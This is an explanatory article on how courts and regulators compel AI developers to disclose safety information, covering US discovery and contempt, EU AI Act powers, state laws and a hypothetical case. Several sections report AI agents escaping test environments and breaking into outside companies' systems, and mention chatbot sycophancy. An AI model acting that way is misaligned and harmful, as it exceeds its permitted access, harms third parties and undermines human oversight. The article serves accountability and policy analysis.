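# Enforcing safety disclosure orders against AI developers that refuse or delay

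## What is a disclosure order, and how does it get from request to penalty?

A disclosure order is a binding demand by a court or regulator that a company hand over information or give access to a system. The order may cover a memo, a database, source code or, for an artificial intelligence (AI) developer, the model itself. The company can obey the order, challenge it, stall or refuse.

Disclosure orders matter for AI safety because most of what an outsider would need to check a safety claim is inside the company. A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its internals, which outsiders cannot see, are its models' weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model behaves), source code, training data, logs, internal test results and unreleased versions. Audit access means access beyond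 the public product, deep enough for an outsider to check the developer's safety claims.

Developers have so far granted most of this access voluntarily and on their own terms. In 2026 autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers then spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that they had seven agreed questions, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information from their report. A legal power to demand access means developers no longer set the terms alone. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, could only engage with developers informally until 2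 August 2026, but since then it has been able to compel them to give access.

### Where the duty comes from

A duty to disclose has four main sources: a lawsuit between the parties, a subpoena to an outsider, a regulator's demand, and a statute that requires disclosure without anyone asking.

Before a trial, each side in a lawsuit can demand evidence from the other, which American lawyers call discovery. Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires both sides to name people with relevant information and to copy or describe the documents they may rely on, without waiting for a request. They have to request any other evidence, as in the copyright lawsuit that The New York Times brought against OpenAI. Discovery can be very extensive, but it is available only to people who have a legal claim, and the material has to be relevant to that claim, so a safety researcher who merely doubts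 a developer's test results cannot use it.

A subpoena can require people outside a lawsuit, such as a cloud company that hosts a developer's models, to provide evidence. It carries the court's authority from the start, and Potter Anderson's *The Basics of Responding to Third-Party Subpoenas in Federal Court* warns that anyone who ignores one risks contempt. Rule 45, in the copy kept by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, requires a judge to cancel or narrow a subpoena that allows too little time or imposes an undue burden. If the subpoena would expose a trade secret, the judge can choose whether to do so.

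A trade secret is commercially valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A customer list or a method for training a model can qualify. The information loses its protection once it is no longer secret, so companies resist showing it even to a few people.

Regulators can start without a lawsuit, usually by sending a request for information, which is a formal written demand for documents or answers by a deadline. Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, a request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and indicate the fines for a wrong or incomplete answer. The AI Office sent its first such requests to developers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

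Whether a company can be fined for ignoring a regulator's request for information can depend on the type of request. The EU's 2003 competition regulation, as published by EUR-Lex (2009), distinguishes a "simple request" from a formal decision. A company faces a fine for answering a simple request falsely, but not for answering late or not at all. Only a decision exposes it to penalties for lateness. The AI Office headed its August letters "Simple request for information", but under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer for failing to comply even with a simple request.

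Finally, a statute can impose a standing duty. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law. California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". Standing duties save the time it takes to demand information, but legislators have to guess in advance what will be worth knowing. California's definition centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk, and Goyal and colleagues point out that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet it.

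### What an order can reach

Documents are the easiest thing to demand from a developer and the easiest for it to hand over. Safety policies, test reports and board minutes reveal a good deal, but the reader still depends on the company's account of its own work. A document may be no more than an assurance. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) mentions that OpenAI attested to METR, a research group that tests AI models, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results.

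Logs go further because they record what a system did. They hold users' prompts, the model's replies and, for an agent (a model that acts through software tools), each action it took. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) sorts investigations by the investigator's level of access, and puts logs and prompts in a middle tier, between outputs alone and full possession of weights and training data. An investigator with logs can reconstruct an incident without relying on the company's summary. Logs also contain users' private conversations, so the developer can object on its customers' behalf as well as its own.

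An evaluator can use training data to infer what a model may have learned, including dangerous material that the filters missed. A detailed breakdown of the data would also show competitors how the developer selects and cleans it. The source code that trains and runs the model shows how a safeguard actually works, but also exposes engineering that competitors would like to copy.

Weights are even more sensitive. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model without the developer, and nobody can recall a leaked copy. An auditor can study a model's internal computations without holding a copy, through a restricted interface on the developer's servers. This can uncover dangerous abilities that questioning alone would miss. But even narrow access reveals some details about the model. Charnock and colleagues explain that an outsider can work out a model's size, for example, from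 the probabilities it assigns to possible next words.

The broadest demand is for employee-level access, which covers the systems, staff and documents that a company's own risk assessors use. It lets evaluators find things they would not have known to request, which also worries developers. In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues list developers' fears that evaluators will accidentally learn trade secrets or find improprieties that create legal trouble. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure for official tests of AI models, nevertheless allows the Commission to demand source code, weights, hosting infrastructure and "all levels of access granted to employees".

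Companies can narrow "employee-like access" considerably when they define it themselves. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators this access in September 2026. When the programme began in November, one safety researcher told NPR that none of the evaluators could read the company's internal Slack messages, and that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of these placements, which gives six people four months of access under "scoped rules of access" and the right to explain the limits publicly.

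The right demand depends on what the auditor is trying to find out. Goyal and colleagues simulated three kinds of audit while varying the auditor's access to the model, number of queries and computing power. Queries and computing power mattered more than access for measuring whether a model treats two groups differently. Access was decisive for detecting a developer that swaps the model's real answers for other ones, and internal access to a single layer made the crucial difference in catching lies by four large language models. The first two experiments used small models built for the purpose, so the exact trade-offs may not carry over to frontier systems. Still, a demand limited to what the question requires is easier to defend before a judge than a demand for everything.

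### One order, from demand to appeal

Suppose an AI agent made by a fictional developer, Larkfield, breaks into a hospital's network, and the hospital sues in a US federal court. On 1 March, the hospital demands Larkfield's internal test results for the agent, the agent's logs for the month of the break-in, and a week of access to the version that was running at the time.

Larkfield normally has 30 days to respond. On the last day, it objects that the demand is too broad, that collecting the logs would cost too much, and that the test results contain trade secrets. A European regulator can lose time even before it sends a request, because the AI Office may first open a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and Article 91 sets no limit on how long that dialogue may last.

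The two sides now have to negotiate. CustomsMobile's copy of Rule 37 requires a party to certify that it tried in good faith to get the material before asking a judge for help. This requirement keeps many disputes out of court, but a reluctant company can also use it to delay for weeks through letters and calls. Larkfield and the hospital spend six weeks arguing over which logs count and who may see them.

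Much of that argument is about safeguards. A protective order is a court order that limits who may see disclosed material and what they may do with it. It might allow only the hospital's outside lawyers and two named experts to see Larkfield's test results, and forbid any use beyond the lawsuit. For code or data, the order can require a review room, which is a controlled place where named experts may read the material, usually on an offline computer. The readers may form what *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls a clean team, a group of people who see confidential information but take no part in their organisation's competitive decisions.

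Another compromise is escrow, in which the company deposits code or other material with a third party, who releases it when stated conditions are met. Escrow suits a case where the hospital doesn't need the agent yet but may later, and it guards against the material disappearing in the meantime.

A secure enclave is a hardware-protected part of a computer that runs a program on data the machine's operator cannot read. In principle, it could let the hospital's expert test the agent without either side seeing the other's secrets. Charnock and colleagues caution that such tools probably need to handle large computations more efficiently and be easier to operate before anyone can rely on them at scale.

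Talks fail, and in mid-May the hospital asks the judge to compel disclosure. Larkfield files its reply, but the judge has other cases and doesn't rule until mid-July. The ruling grants the hospital nearly everything, under a protective order, with a deadline of 15 August. The hospital's demand becomes a disclosure order only with this ruling. Larkfield asks for three more weeks and gets them. The European Commission may likewise extend a deadline if the developer gives reasons before it expires, but it has to consider whether the extension would harm the investigation.

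On 5 September Larkfield delivers a summary of its tests, logs with no timestamps, and access to the agent so slow that the expert can run only a few trials a day. Each of these is arguably compliance. The hospital's expert needs three weeks to establish what is missing, and those who must prove it have not seen the full set. The EU's implementing regulation tries to prevent some of these problems. An "inoperable or unusable" document does not count as received, access must be free of constraints that "materially impede" the evaluation, and the Commission can specify minimum speeds in advance. Even so, the sender of an unusable file gets a reasonable time to fix it, which allows further delay.

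In October the hospital returns to court to enforce the order. Under Rule 37, as Florida Justice's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 37* summarises it, the judge can penalise the disobedient side by treating disputed facts as established, barring it from using certain evidence, or striking out its pleadings. Such a penalty could win the hospital its case, but it would do little for anyone who wants to know how the agent behaves, because the lawsuit could end without the test results being disclosed.

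To get the material itself, the judge can hold the company in civil contempt, which means finding that it is disobeying the court's order and imposing a penalty that ends when it complies. For a company, the penalty is usually a coercive fine, meant to force compliance rather than punish, that grows until the company obeys. In mid-November the judge fines Larkfield a daily sum until it delivers the material.

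The European regulators' equivalent is the periodic penalty payment, which they usually set per day. Under the EU's competition regulation, it can reach 5% of a company's average daily turnover for each day the company fails to comply. For a company with a yearly turnover of €36.5 billion, that is €5 million a day. The same regulation caps the one-off fine for a late or incomplete answer at 1% of yearly turnover, which is €365 million for this company. At the maximum rates, the total of the daily payments exceeds the one-off fine after 73 days, whatever the company's size.

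Larkfield appeals. American companies generally have to wait until the end of the case to appeal a disclosure order. In Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter (2009), the US Supreme Court applied this rule even to confidential communications with lawyers. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter* (2009) lists the ways around the rule that the Court pointed to: a party can ask for special permission to appeal, petition a higher court to intervene, or defy the order and appeal the resulting sanction. In the EU, part of the delay comes before the penalty, because the Commission must first send a developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine, and suspend payment while the case runs.

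### Refusal and delay

If Larkfield had announced in July that it would hand over nothing, the hospital could have sought a contempt finding as soon as the deadline passed. An open refusal is a single, clear fact that a judge can act on. A company that refuses is not always acting in bad faith, since defying an order is one of the few ways to get an early appeal. The fitting remedy is a daily fine, which increases the pressure until the company complies.

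Larkfield's actual conduct is harder to punish. It objected on time, negotiated as the rules required, asked politely for one extension and delivered something, and more than eight months passed before it paid anything. A daily fine does little here until someone can specify exactly what the company still has to hand over. Courts and regulators therefore have to act earlier, with precise requests, staged deadlines and required file formats. In stubborn cases they also have to appoint a monitor, an outside person or committee that checks from inside the company whether it obeys. The AI Act gives regulators weaker tools for this than EU competition law does. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but it mentions periodic penalty payments only in passing and sets no daily rate.

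Delay also does more harm when the evidence is an AI model. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as enough for most outside evaluations, and Charnock and colleagues observe that a model may change significantly even within that period. After eight months, Larkfield may have retired the agent that broke into the hospital, and routine deletion may have erased its logs. If Larkfield had a duty to keep the logs, their loss is spoliation, and the court can penalise it but can't recover them. The hospital's lawyers should ask the judge in March, before any argument about access begins, to order Larkfield to preserve the agent and its logs.

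## What can the European Commission demand from an AI developer?

The European Commission can demand a frontier developer's internals without suing. This power comes from the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks. According to the Commission's guidance, the rules apply to any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever it is located. The Act adds stricter duties for developers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. These developers have to assess and reduce the harm their models could do across the EU.

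### From dialogue to recall

The AI Office usually starts by talking to developers. Their duties took effect in August 2025, a year before the enforcement powers, and in the meantime the office held "technical compliance dialogues" with them. The European Commission still calls these dialogues a "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where they are not enough.

Dialogue had produced mixed results by then. In March 2026 an AI Office official said that some smaller companies had been forthcoming but larger ones hesitated to share information, including the already mandatory summary of training data, as Bertuzzi reported in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (2026). The Commission had no power to demand access to Anthropic's Mythos model, but two months later its officials were preparing to visit San Francisco to ask for it, according to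 Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026).

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to use Article 91 of the AI Act to demand the documentation that the Act requires a developer to draw up, plus any other information "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". A reluctant developer's most obvious objection is that a question goes further than the assessment requires. A developer may let its lawyers answer, but it remains responsible if the answer is wrong or incomplete.

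Documents may not settle whether a model is safe, so the Act also lets the AI Office test the model itself. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two grounds for a test. To check a developer's compliance, the office can evaluate a model only if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, so a thin reply to a request for information can give it legal grounds for a test. To investigate a systemic risk, the office doesn't have to ask for documents first. It can act on a formal alert from the scientific panel, which the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes as an advisory body of 60 independent experts. In either case, the office must first consult the AI Board, where the member states sit.

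The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists three kinds of measure the Commission can require from a developer: steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, steps to reduce a systemic risk, and restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. The provision on compliance leaves out Article 55, which contains the extra safety duties for the most capable models. To order a safety fix, the Commission therefore has to rely on the provision on systemic risk. That provision applies only where an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", so a developer can delay the fix by delaying the evaluation.

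Article 93 sets no such condition for a recall, except the general requirement that a measure be necessary and appropriate. On 11 September 2026, after a series of incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that "in extreme cases" it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) noted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised the possibility of a recall publicly in response to specific incidents.

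If a developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. This is quicker than a contested case, but it may end the inquiry before anyone outside the company has examined the model. The Commission can reopen the case if the developer breaks its commitments or if its decision was based on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information.

### What access to a model includes

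Article 92 covers access through an application programming interface (API, which lets one program send requests to another) and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The details are in Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, which entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Article 2 of the regulation covers source code, weights, hosting infrastructure and employee-level access, and also allows evaluators to inspect and modify the system's state while they interact with the model. For example, they could alter part of the model's internal computation and see whether its answer changes.

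The European Commission must demand access through a formal decision that names the technical means, the components, the conditions and the deadline. The access must also be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation. An evaluator who wants to know whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice about chemistry might need only the API and a version without safety filters, so a demand for the weights as well would be easier to challenge.

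A developer might also argue that the regulation goes further than the Act. Article 92 mentions source code but not weights, and an implementing regulation can fill in a law's details but can't extend its scope. The Commission would probably answer that "further appropriate technical means" is broad enough to include weights, and that some evaluations are impossible without them. The Commission's reading seems more natural, since "including" introduces source code as an example rather than a complete list, but no court has ruled on it.

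Article 2 of the regulation also lets the Commission require a developer to switch off any logging that could track the Commission's access, to the extent necessary to keep the evaluation sound and confidential. Developers routinely log what users send to their models, and a developer that could read the Commission's test questions would learn what the evaluators suspected. It could then prepare explanations or adjust the model before the next round. Developers have reason to worry about switching off logs, because they also use access logs to detect theft of their models' weights. The words "to the extent necessary" allow a compromise, such as recording which accounts connect but not what they ask.

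The AI Office has few people to carry out the evaluation. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gives a similar figure of 40, which covers everyone in the office who works on AI safety. The Commission can appoint outside experts, either from the scientific panel or after an open call.

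Article 3 requires the Commission to weigh each expert's independence, including any shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with the developer or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. The precaution is sensible, but many of the people who know how to test frontier models learned by working with the companies that make them. Apollo Research, for example, has evaluators placed inside OpenAI. The Commission can still appoint such experts, but it must take the relationship into account, and the developer can object. An objection can end an appointment only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the criteria, so a company can't easily use objections to remove one evaluator after another.

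Article 13 requires the Commission to weigh the developer's right to be heard against the need for speed, but it does not limit the number or length of extensions. A developer could therefore delay for months by repeatedly requesting more time if the Commission is lenient.

Article 14 is stricter about files. A document counts as received only on the day the Commission acknowledges it, and not at all if it is unusable, has a signature the Commission can't verify, or contains "viruses, malware or other threats". The malware rule could cause trouble in the most important cases. If an AI agent broke into another company's network, its logs may contain the code it used, and a complete copy of those logs might count as not received. The Commission can avoid this by agreeing in advance on a safe way to deliver them. It can also ask for a live feed instead, since Article 14 lets it define how and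 for how long a developer shares information in real time.

None of these provisions lets a developer refuse because the material is confidential. The regulation protects business secrets after the Commission has received them, mainly by restricting who else may see them. The Commission can ask a developer to justify its confidentiality claims document by document, and can treat the material as non-confidential if the developer doesn't respond.

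### One fine or a daily penalty?

A developer that refuses faces a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of its turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to developers with a turnover below €500 million, so one with a turnover of €100 million could in theory be fined 15% of its turnover. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Lawfare put the 3% limit at more than €9 billion.

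Article 101 bases the maximum fine on turnover in the "preceding financial year". If that means the year before the Commission imposes the fine, the maximum for a developer whose turnover doubles from one year to the next will double on 1 January. Delay could then raise the maximum fine for a fast-growing developer, although the actual fine must still be proportionate.

Lawfare also gave a lower ceiling, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for developers that withhold information or access. The text that the European Commission publishes contains no such lower tier. Refusing to answer, denying access, ignoring a required measure and breaking the underlying safety rules all carry the same maximum fine. This matters for deterrence because, with a lower ceiling for refusals, a company that had committed a serious breach could limit its losses by withholding the proof.

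The Commission has to show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. The developer's written reply to the preliminary findings may be up to 50 pages long, excluding annexes. The developer must be given at least 21 days to write it. The March 2026 draft of the implementing regulation set that minimum at 14 days, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026).

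It is less clear whether the Commission can fine a developer for each day it fails to comply. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments in passing, in the sentence on how to set the amount of a penalty, and the implementing regulation mentions them in its rules on time limits, so someone drafting these texts evidently had daily penalties in mind.

The sentence that grants the power to penalise developers, however, mentions only fines, whereas the EU's competition regulation has a separate provision for daily penalties. Setting a time limit for imposing a daily penalty doesn't create the power to impose one, and an implementing regulation cannot add a punishment missing from the law it implements. The better reading is that the Commission can impose a fine after the fact but not a daily penalty. A developer ordered to pay a daily penalty would have a good case before the Court of Justice.

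The Commission must consider how long an infringement lasted when it sets a fine, so a year's silence should bring a larger fine than a week's. A company also can't simply wait for the case to expire. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and that period starts only when continuing misconduct ends. Each new request for information or invitation to a dialogue restarts the period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time in court. But once the Commission has fined a company, the fine doesn't increase if the company keeps refusing. The Commission would have to bring a new case, perhaps by sending another request and fining the company for ignoring it.

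In an emergency, Article 5 of the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission needs preliminary evidence of an infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. Refusing to hand over test results could count as an infringement, but would not by itself establish such a risk. The power may also be open to challenge, because Articles 91 to 93 and 101 of the Act do not mention interim measures.

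The Commission apparently can't search a developer's offices under this part of the Act. Neither Articles 91 to 93 nor the implementing regulation lets it enter premises, whereas EU competition officials can arrive unannounced and copy a company's files. The closest it can get to a search is demanding access to hosting infrastructure, which the developer still has to grant. These provisions also don't allow the Commission to install a permanent monitor, as it once tried to do at Microsoft before an EU court annulled the arrangement. The Commission therefore depends on the developer to find and preserve the evidence.

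The Commission's powers over finished products, such as chatbots and agents, may be wider. Lawfare reported in May 2026 that a pending package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, would make the Commission's AI Office the sole supervisor of AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model. That supervision would rest on other provisions of the Act, which could give the office other investigative powers.

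### The first requests

Three weeks after receiving its new powers, the AI Office used them in the letters of 24 August 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, described the letters two days later in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. The AI Office also sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions.

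News reports have tended to merge the two sets of questions. MLex reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests about safety, security and training. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) gave the same total and described the requests as preliminary to any formal investigation. But Euractiv reported that fewer companies had to answer the safety questions. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers before the AI Office, also wrote that only developers whose models carry systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

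Virkkunen said some developers received no security questions because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. Cooperation may therefore spare a company a formal demand. Lawfare pointed to a similar incentive in the Commission's guidelines, under which developers that haven't signed the EU's code of practice can expect more requests and more detailed ones.

Article 91 provides that the developer "shall supply the information requested", so an answer is mandatory even under the heading "Simple request for information". In practice, though, the Commission seems to follow the gentler procedure of competition law. According to Euractiv, if a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one.

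The caution may stem from the wording of Article 91, which requires a warning about fines for wrong or incomplete answers but not about fines for failing to answer. A request for access under Article 92, by contrast, must mention the fine for refusing. A developer fined for not answering a first letter could complain that nobody had warned it. A second letter with an explicit warning would remove that argument, but it would add another deadline, which the company could also ask to extend.

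### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations (Faisal, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). By 31 July the Commission was in talks with both companies (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). In September the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report about OpenAI agents taking over a German website (The Star, *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site*, 2026).

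Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). It is not clear how these requests relate to the August letters. In Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen described requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring, the same subjects as in August, but named no companies. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, places the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in October. The Commission reportedly wanted more detail about the break-ins and about whether they had affected organisations based in the EU.

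Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and both companies' models escaped during tests. On one reading, a company therefore has no obligations to the Commission for a model it has not yet placed on the market. The exemption has a sensible purpose, since developers need to test dangerous behaviour in a laboratory to prevent it elsewhere, and they might test less if failed experiments could lead to fines.

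According to Faisal, Commission officials instead argue that the research exemption no longer protects a developer once its agent causes harm outside the laboratory, for instance to Hugging Face's users in the EU. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could also count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The worry behind this position is that if the exemption covers everything before release, a developer could run its most capable models internally for months, and the Commission could do nothing under the Act until one was on sale.

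Whether the exemption applies may depend on the model. Faisal reports that Anthropic's incidents involved Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased test model. A test of a model already on the EU market doesn't take place "before" its release, so the exemption doesn't seem to apply. For the unreleased model, the exemption's wording favours the developers and doesn't obviously support the Commission's argument about effects.

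The Commission has a stronger legal basis for asking about the incidents than for punishing them. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell other models in the EU, and Article 91 covers any information necessary to assess whether a company meets its duties for those models. How a developer contains its agents during tests may well be relevant to how it manages risk in general. The Commission also needs some facts, such as which model escaped and whether it was already on the market, to decide whether the exemption applies, so a company that cited the exemption as grounds for not answering would be withholding the evidence needed to check its claim.

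Neither company appears to have tried this. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg in early December that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing both companies' replies. The Commission has not said what the replies contained or whether either company asked for more time. Stanciuc reports that formal proceedings could open in December or be delayed until January.

Other developers have an interest in the outcome. In September, Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026). The Commission can keep asking questions or demand access to a model without opening proceedings, which it needs only if it wants to impose a fine.

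## What can authorities in the United States and elsewhere demand?

The European Commission can order a test of a developer's model, but no American authority has a similar power. California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to publish and report certain facts about safety, but their laws do not provide for inspections of the companies. State attorneys general, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and congressional committees can demand far more, mostly under laws older than the AI industry. A company that refuses their demands usually pays no penalty until a court orders it to comply.

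### Duties to publish and report

California's SB 53 requires AI developers to publish or report information about their own conduct, but it doesn't give officials the power to check that information through inspections. According to the National Law Review, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the office a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models every three months.

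California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* penalizes large developers that withhold a required document, fail to report an incident, make a prohibited false statement or break their own safety framework (the published plan for managing catastrophic risk). Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law follow the same pattern. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July. The comparison below draws mainly on *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The information on New York's penalties comes from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and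 the information on its enforcers comes from Davis Polk.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but audits and frameworks from January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
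| Enforced by | Attorney General | Attorney General and the new office | Attorney General |

These penalties are small for the companies they cover. All three laws set the threshold for a large developer at $500 million in yearly revenue, so $1 million is at most 0.2% of such a company's revenue. The EU's limit for a company of that size is at least 15 times as high. Amendments to SB 53 cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. New York also reduced its penalties by a factor of ten. California's amendments also limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm, and required confidential summaries of risk assessments for internal models instead of publication.

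A reporting duty can help authorities obtain a developer's internal records. If a developer promises constant monitoring of its agents in its published framework and an employee reveals that nobody was monitoring them, California's Attorney General can sue over the broken promise and use discovery to obtain the logs. The Attorney General first needs enough evidence to bring the case, which is one reason the state laws also protect whistleblowers.

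The yearly Illinois audit comes closest to an inspection. An independent auditor with expertise in frontier safety will report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and explain each deviation. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state's emergency agency and Attorney General. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that only the disclosure statements and whistleblower rules start in 2027, so no mandatory audit has taken place yet.

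The auditor checks compliance with the Illinois law and the company's internal controls, not whether the model is safe, so a developer that faithfully follows a weak framework could pass. A developer that skips the audit risks a $1 million penalty for a first violation, which may cost it less than a thorough audit with bad results.

### California's case against OpenAI

The clearest test of these powers in 2026 came under older laws. On 16 November, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. SB 53 would have been an awkward basis for the case because, as Goyal and colleagues pointed out, the break-in fell outside its definition of a critical safety incident.

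Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. It also accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes this alleged refusal as stonewalling.

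OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office and will continue to do so. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) quotes its spokesman as saying the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that he said every major AI lab has identified. No court has decided who is right. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, so the company did disclose something important. But investigators can't tell from a total what each agent did, or whether the company could have stopped it. Still, seven weeks is a short time to produce records on that scale, and companies often deliver documents in batches.

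If someone refuses a subpoena from California's Attorney General, the Attorney General can petition a court for an order to comply, and anyone who disobeys that order risks contempt. A full lawsuit lets the Attorney General demand more evidence through discovery, but it is slower, and OpenAI can try to have the case dismissed before it hands over much. The penalty under the Unfair Competition Law is at most $2,500 per violation, so the total would depend on how the judge counts violations.

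Other states have also made demands. On 3 August, 15 states called on OpenAI to explain the break-in, according to the Iowa Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). In June, a larger coalition had asked the company about a wide range of topics. eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (2026) reported that 42 states were involved and highlighted sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter users. OpenAI told Bloomberg Law that it was cooperating, as reported in *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026).

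Alabama's subpoena shows how careful drafting can prevent arguments about scope. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) defined the "July 2026 Intrusion" as every event described in, or related to, OpenAI's own blog post and Hugging Face's technical report, as both pages appeared on specified dates in August. OpenAI therefore can't claim not to know which incident Alabama means, and editing the post would not change what it must produce. The subpoena also defines "OpenAI" to include affiliates, employees and board members, which makes it harder for the company to object that another part of the group holds the documents.

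### Federal demands

The FTC enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are subpoenas an agency can issue before filing a case. In each demand, which ran to more than 50 pages, the FTC asked for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. The FTC also plans to make senior executives testify.

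The request covers marketing material because the FTC's authority is over harm to consumers, and a company that advertised careful testing while its agents broke into websites may have deceived its customers. This legal basis also limits the FTC. It can demand documents, written answers and testimony, but its statute has no provision for running experiments on a developer's unreleased models.

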